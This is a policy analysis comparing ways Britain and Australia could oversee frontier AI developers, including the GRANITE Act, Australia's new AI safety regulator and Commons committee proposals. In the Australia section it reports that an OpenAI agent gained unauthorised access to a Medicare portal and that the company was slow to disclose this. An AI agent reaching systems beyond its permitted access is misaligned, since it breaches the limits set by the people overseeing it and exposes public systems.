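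### What the GRANITE Act would catch

The federal GRANITE Act is a useful test because a judge would have to apply its definition of a foreign censorship law to a particular rule. The definition covers laws that restrict expression, target its content, or compel disclosure that chills it, but only if they also conflict with the First Amendment.

Suppose first that Britain extends the Online Safety Act as planned, and Ofcom fines an American company because its chatbot encouraged users to harm themselves. The duty targets content, so it would meet the first part of the definition if the judge treated the chatbot's answers as expression. The constitutional part would depend on the material:

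- **Abuse images of real children:** the First Amendment does not protect these, so the bill would probably not cover a fine over them.
- **Invented images of children who do not exist:** the Supreme Court held in 2002 that some of these are protected, so a broad British rule could conflict with American law.
- **Encouraging suicide:** in 2014 Minnesota's highest court struck down a ban on encouraging or advising suicide but upheld a ban on assisting it. A British duty that covered encouragement could well fall within the bill.

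The bill would therefore catch at least part of the chatbot rule, unless American courts decide that chatbot output is not speech at all.

Suppose a separate British AI law requires a developer to test whether its model can help make a biological weapon, and to hand over the results in confidence. The developer could argue under the disclosure clause that the tests single out a subject, and that it would make its model refuse more questions if it knew an official would read the answers. But it would also have to show a conflict with the First Amendment, and a demand for factual test results about a commercial product looks more like Cronan's calorie count than California's questions about extremism. The bill would probably not cover this rule. A duty to protect the model's weights from theft would be even further from the definition.

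An order to halt the model would be a closer case. The developer would say the order silenced millions of conversations, and the overseer would reply that it acted for security reasons. The nearest precedent favours the overseer. In January 2025 the US Supreme Court upheld a law that would ban TikTok in America unless its Chinese owner sold it, because the government was concerned about a foreign adversary's access to users' data. But that was an American law about a foreign company, and judges may defer less to a British agency that wants to stop an American one.

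Byrne reads the bill as also letting firms such as Cloudflare, which helps deliver other companies' websites, challenge foreign orders to cut off a customer. If he is right, an American cloud company could go to court over a British demand to stop running a customer's model. The company would still need to show that the law behind the demand met the definition.

These results depend on keeping the two kinds of rule in separate laws. NetChoice, the trade group that backs the bill, cites an EU fine that it admits was not really about content "in the traditional sense". It objects anyway because the EU imposed the fine under a law built around duties over speech. It could make the same objection to a biological weapons test if Parliament put it in the Online Safety Act next to the rules on self-harm and pornography. If a judge then applied the bill's definition to the whole Act, the developer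 would have a better argument than if the test had its own statute.

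## Which bodies governments have chosen or proposed for frontier AI

The fourth premise of the argument against Ofcom and eSafety is that a different body would not attract the same distrust. Australia will soon test this premise, since its government announced a new AI safety regulator in November 2026 to supervise frontier developers. eSafety kept its role over chatbots and social media. Britain has not chosen a body to supervise frontier developers, and its business secretary argues against the kind of law that would create that role.

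### Australia's new regulator

In July 2026 the Australian government still planned to rely on its existing agencies. Andrew Charlton, a minister, said it would pursue AI safety through "every relevant agency and regulator", according to Kate Chaney's *Labor signals stronger approach to AI risks* (2026), from an independent MP's website. He distinguished the everyday harms of AI already in use from frontier risks, which could create entirely new kinds of harm.

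In a joint release from the Attorney-General's Department, ministers divided responsibility for everyday harms. The communications minister would lead on a duty of care for AI companies, the Attorney-General on privacy, and the employment minister on AI at work. According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, Australia's AI Safety Institute would test AI systems and advise existing regulators. eSafety would have been one of several agencies dealing with AI companies, and no regulator would have had frontier risks as its main job.

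The Australian government changed course after an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access in June to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026) made the incident public on 24 September. OpenAI had taken months to tell the government. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said the effect on government systems was minor but called the access and the delay "completely unacceptable".

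Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the new regulator on 10 November. It would enforce legal standards on every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia, as The New Indian Express' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports. White, in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, describes what developers would have to do:

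- Keep models secure during both development and deployment.
- Assess the risks.
- Have independent experts evaluate their models.
- Publish their safety and security frameworks, and keep doing so.
- Report incidents to the regulator promptly.

The regulator could impose "significant" penalties and would work with the AI Safety Institute, which has the technical staff. Albanese said in July that new national AI standards would become law early in 2027, according to the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making. This was before the Medicare incident became public, so the timetable may have changed.

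Almost none of these duties requires an official to judge what a model may say. The main risk of that lies in how an incident is defined. A government review of the breach made 18 recommendations, including that developers must report unauthorised access and system breaches. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, spoke of mandatory reporting "when artificial intelligence goes rogue". Both descriptions fit security failures rather than disputed speech.

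### Why not eSafety?

On 10 November, ministers cited security and slow reporting as their reasons. Marles wanted independent assessments and closer cooperation among agencies such as the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles electronic intelligence and cyber security. Burke wanted companies to report incidents immediately. Neither reason concerns eSafety's reputation. Parliament also gave eSafety more powers two weeks later, which suggests that ministers did not consider it discredited.

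A simpler explanation is that the government was responding to a computer security failure, and eSafety doesn't regulate computer security. Australia's choice is therefore poor evidence that the censorship dispute disqualified eSafety. It better supports the view that a government can give oversight of frontier AI to another body without first deciding whether the critics are right.

eSafety will still matter to AI developers, because the new duty of care covers chatbots. A company whose chatbot talks to teenagers and can also find security holes would write one risk assessment for eSafety and another for the AI regulator. If the company resents how eSafety treats its chatbot, it can at least take that up with different people from those who receive its incident reports. But it might not bother to distinguish between two agencies of the same government, particularly if both want the same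 documents in the same month.

### An easier start in Parliament

Supervising frontier AI has met less opposition in Canberra than the duty of care did. In August, Parliament set up a bipartisan committee on AI, with Senator Jonno Duniam of the opposition Liberal Party as one of its co-chairs. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that on 12 October the committee advised Albanese that the government should place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. The committee also wanted companies to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia.

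The committee's final report in November had more than 40 recommendations. According to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*, these included a permanent parliamentary committee to monitor AI, alongside the proposed regulator.

A committee that included colleagues of the Liberal leader, Angus Taylor, asked for experts to be stationed inside companies, even though Taylor had attacked the duty of care as censorship. Stationing experts inside a company is in some ways more intrusive than anything eSafety does.

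The new regulator differs from eSafety in its task as well as its name, so this may not support the fourth premise. The Liberals might have accepted the same security duties for eSafety, and they might still object to the new regulator when they see the bill. The committee's work shows that politicians who fear censorship can support intrusive AI oversight, but not how much the choice of agency contributed to that support.

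OpenAI has also been fairly accommodating. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the committee that the company would support mandatory reporting of incidents like the one in June. He was apologising for that breach at the time, so it would have been hard for him to refuse, but he accepted in principle one of the duties that an overseer would find hardest to enforce without a company's help.

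### What the Commons committee wants

Britain's AI Security Institute tests models but has no power to demand access to them. In *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praises the institute's work but stresses that it "is not a regulator". The committee, which has Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat members, argues that voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee that the institute sees a model before release or hears about an incident. It adds that cooperation does not guarantee that anyone will act if the institute thinks a model is dangerous and the company disagrees.

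The ten gaps listed in the report cover much of what an overseer would do. Besides the power to compel access, the missing measures include independent checks on companies' safety claims, mandatory incident reports, a power to halt deployment, and protection for whistleblowers. Oversight of unreleased models is also on the list. That would matter in a case like the Medicare one, since OpenAI responded by improving its monitoring of models in training, a stage that a law limited to products on sale could miss.

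The summary does not assign these powers to Ofcom or any other named regulator. It says that the government, accountable to Parliament and informed by research, must ultimately decide what level of risk is acceptable. This has democratic appeal because elected politicians would answer for the limits they set, while a technical agency would check whether models exceeded them.

But critics could call the arrangement censorship if ministers could define harm broadly. Australia's government had to give up a ministerial power to classify new online harms before its duty of care passed. A British minister could probably limit AI help with nerve gas without much objection, but limiting "harmful" political persuasion would give critics a better case against the AI law than they have against most of Ofcom's work.

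The committee discusses five approaches to digital risks and thinks Britain may need all of them, because each has limits on its own:

- Specific laws against known risks.
- A legal duty on AI developers to prevent harm.
- A framework of digital rights, with protections and remedies.
- Criminal penalties for people who misuse models.
- International cooperation, including a convention on AI safety.

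These proposals differ a good deal in how close they come to regulating speech. A general duty to prevent harm would raise the same question as Australia's duty of care about how clearly the law defines the harm. Digital rights could offset the effects of a vague definition if they gave users a remedy for wrongful refusals as well as for harmful answers.

An international convention would do the most to address the complaint that one country is making rules for everyone, but it would also take the longest. The committee is collecting evidence on how Britain could use its 2027 G20 presidency to secure one.

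### The clause in the cyber security bill

The British government had already sought some compulsory powers through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. In May 2026, an MP or peer asked about AI in the bill, and a minister replied that it covered data centres and that the government would keep the matter under review, according to Westminster Brief. In October, the government added a clause about AI developers to the bill.

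Elle Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026) describes proposed powers that could reach AI developers wherever they are based. A developer could count as a critical supplier if a British energy company or data centre uses its model or builds on its openly downloadable weights. The government could then inspect the developer, test its systems or require it to run tests, and impose sanctions if it refused.

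She objects that this gives ministers very broad discretion over companies anywhere in the world. She also objects to the timing, because the government introduced the clause at the last substantive stage for amendments and left little more than one day to debate it in both Houses. And she worries about access to frontier models, because Britain has no general-purpose frontier developer and so depends on American and Chinese models, including for finding flaws in its own software.

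She accepts that AI is risky and that government has a role in reducing the risk, and none of her objections are about censorship. Her complaints about foreign reach and lost access would apply equally to Ofcom, a new agency or a minister. Her complaint about scrutiny would also apply to a new agency if it were created after one afternoon of debate.

The objection to foreign reach is weaker when a developer knowingly sells to a British power company, since Britain has an ordinary interest in what runs its grid. It is stronger when anyone can download the model, because a Chinese laboratory could become a critical British supplier without signing a contract or knowing that a power company uses its model. Britain would then have the legal power to inspect the laboratory but almost no practical way to do so.

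As evidence on access, she cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, relative to the United States. The British figure can't measure the effect of a British frontier AI law, because Britain didn't have one, so privacy rules, online safety rules or commercial decisions must explain it. The difference between Britain and the EU is a better indication of how an AI law affects access, though the two also differ in other ways. Four percentage points matters to businesses that want the newest model, but it is well short of losing access altogether.

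### "Not something any one country could pass"

On 6 December 2026, Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected calls for a law to slow or regulate frontier AI (Constantin, 2026, *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*). He saw a serious risk that Britain would legislate and then lose access to the models, and he thought a country with rules but no AI companies to apply them to was no better off than one with the companies and no rules. He also said that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty, and that no country could pass such a law on its own.

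His claim about a single country is wrong if taken literally, because Australia plans to require independent evaluation and California already makes large developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks. His more serious, practical point is that if a law drove developers away, British companies would lose tools for defending their computers, while attackers abroad would keep theirs.

Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons committee, replies that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Parliament does have that authority, but Reynolds is mostly talking about whether companies would accept the terms. The leading developers have reason to accept them, since they would lose British customers by leaving.

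What happens in Australia may settle part of this argument, because it is a smaller market that developers can leave more easily. If developers accept independent evaluation there and keep releasing their best models, Reynolds will find it harder to argue that Britain can't ask for the same. His warning will be much more credible than it is now if they start to skip Australia.

Reynolds's position is also somewhat at odds with the October clause, under which the government could require a foreign developer to run tests. One could argue that they are compatible because the clause protects essential services, while Reynolds was rejecting a general duty to test every frontier model before release. But a developer willing to withdraw from Britain over a general duty might also stop selling to power companies if the clause required it to run tests.

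Constantin also cites a Guardian report that bears directly on the fourth premise. British officials fear that the AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American tools if a new regulator is created. That regulator would have no record of policing posts, so in the officials' judgement developers' goodwill depends at least partly on not facing compulsion from anyone. The report describes a fear, not what any company has said, and the fear suits a government that doesn't want to legislate. But this discouraging report is the closest thing to evidence on how creating a new regulator would go.

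The access is worth protecting because a government would want warnings before release like the institute's recent finding that two OpenAI tools could break its hardest hacking test in five hours. Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, wants testing before release to become the norm. Reynolds opposes making it a legal duty, but does not necessarily disagree with Metreweli.

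### The case for the regulators that already exist

Ofcom and eSafety could start sooner than any new body, which is a large advantage. They already have investigators, lawyers and procedures, and the High Court has upheld Ofcom's use of its information power against some of the companies that build AI. A new agency would probably have to go through a similar court case before developers took its demands seriously.

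They also see AI where people use it. Grok, for example, is both a language model and a feature of a social network, so an agency that investigates one will learn something about the other. A government witness told a UK parliamentary committee that the AI Security Institute often speaks to Ofcom, partly so that Ofcom can use its powers "upstream", before harm reaches the public.

Julie Inman Grant, the eSafety Commissioner, has called for powers to carry out technical inspections of platforms and AI systems. Her long dispute with X over its incomplete answers about child abuse material may explain why. Inspectors who could examine a system directly would rely less on the company's written account of it.

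The same power to inspect looks more threatening in an agency that can also order posts removed. An official could examine how a platform ranks or filters lawful opinions, then use the findings to press for changes. Legal limits could prevent that, but eSafety's informal alert about Celine Baumgarten's post shows why critics wouldn't want to rely on them. An AI overseer with no removal powers could make a similar inspection with less cause for suspicion.

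Another objection to these agencies, unrelated to censorship, is that frontier AI would compete with their existing work for money and senior staff. Parents, charities and ministers already press both of them to do more about children's use of social media, and Ofcom admits it works too slowly. The agencies could easily prioritise harms that are in the newspapers every week over AI dangers that have not yet happened.

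### Four designs compared

Governments have four main options, and can combine them. The ratings below are judgements based on the disputes so far.

| Design | Example | Exposure to the censorship charge | Exposure to the extraterritoriality charge | Start-up cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Extend the content regulator** | Ofcom's planned role over standalone chatbots | High | High | Low for enforcement, high for expert AI testing |
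| **Create a new body** | Australia's AI safety regulator | Low if its law avoids lawful speech | High | Highest, and slowest |
| **Empower a testing institute** | Britain's AI Security Institute, with legal powers | Low, with the same condition | Low now, high once it can compel foreign firms | Medium, mostly lawyers and investigators |
| **Use security agencies** | Early model access for Australian agencies | Low, but suspicion of surveillance | Medium, depending on what triggers access | Medium, since they have secure facilities and cyber experts |

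The column on extraterritoriality varies least because the charge concerns an agency's powers, and every serious overseer needs some power over foreign companies. The AI Security Institute mostly avoids this charge today, even though the British government told Parliament in February 2025 that the institute would test models "wherever they come from, open or closed" and share the research with allies (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Few people object because the institute works in partnership with developers. If Parliament let it demand models and fine companies that refused, an American developer would have much the same complaint against it as against Ofcom.

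Giving the institute enforcement powers could also hurt its existing work, because an engineer may talk more freely to a researcher who can't fine her employer. Australia's plan partly addresses this by keeping the institute separate from the regulator that imposes penalties. But the two would work together, so a developer would have to assume that what it told the institute might reach the regulator.

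Security agencies would be better suited to some of the work than any civilian regulator. The Australian Signals Directorate helped to investigate the Medicare breach, and such agencies already exchange secrets with their American counterparts. The Australian committee's proposal also addresses the complaint about foreign reach by making early access a condition of training in Australia, but a company that trains only in America could ignore that condition.

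Spy agencies work in secret, so they can't easily publish their reasons or consult on their methods. Doing both helps make a regulator's decisions acceptable to people who dislike them. The Signals Directorate also carries out offensive cyber operations, so a developer might reasonably ask whether an agency that found a dangerous hacking ability in its model would want the ability fixed or would rather keep it for its own use.

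Costs are hard to compare precisely, but Ofcom's online safety work alone has an annual budget of £72 million. An AI overseer would supervise far fewer companies but need much more expensive staff. The Commons committee warns that Britain can't manage AI safety unless the government can assemble the right skills. A new body would have to compete with the institutes, the security agencies and the developers for the same small group of experts. Putting the institute's staff inside the regulator would save money, but it would carry the risk to candour just described.

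### Which objections a new body would remove

A new body would start without eSafety's defeats in the Elston and Baumgarten cases, and nobody could accuse its staff of having ordered posts removed. Its demands would probably also be made under a separate law from the rules on speech. These advantages are larger in Australia than in Britain, because Ofcom has never had the power to order individual posts removed.

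These bodies could still be accused of censorship or given duties that involve policing speech. The US government accused its own AI institute of censorship when renaming it, although the institute had only tested models by agreement with their developers. A legislature that created a body to prevent cyberattacks could later add misinformation to the body's duties after a troubled election campaign.

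Other objections would apply to any agency that did the work. American companies would still receive demands from a foreign government, and a new body would have just as much trouble collecting fines abroad. Developers would still complain about cost and could threaten to release their models elsewhere first. Elle Smith and Reynolds both make such arguments without mentioning censorship, which suggests that the fourth premise is true of only part of the opposition.

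Unlike Ofcom and eSafety, a new body would also take time to set up. Australia has announced its regulator but still has to pass the law and hire the staff. Until then, the government has no AI regulator to receive a report if another agent gets into its systems, and it may again have to depend on the developer to come forward.
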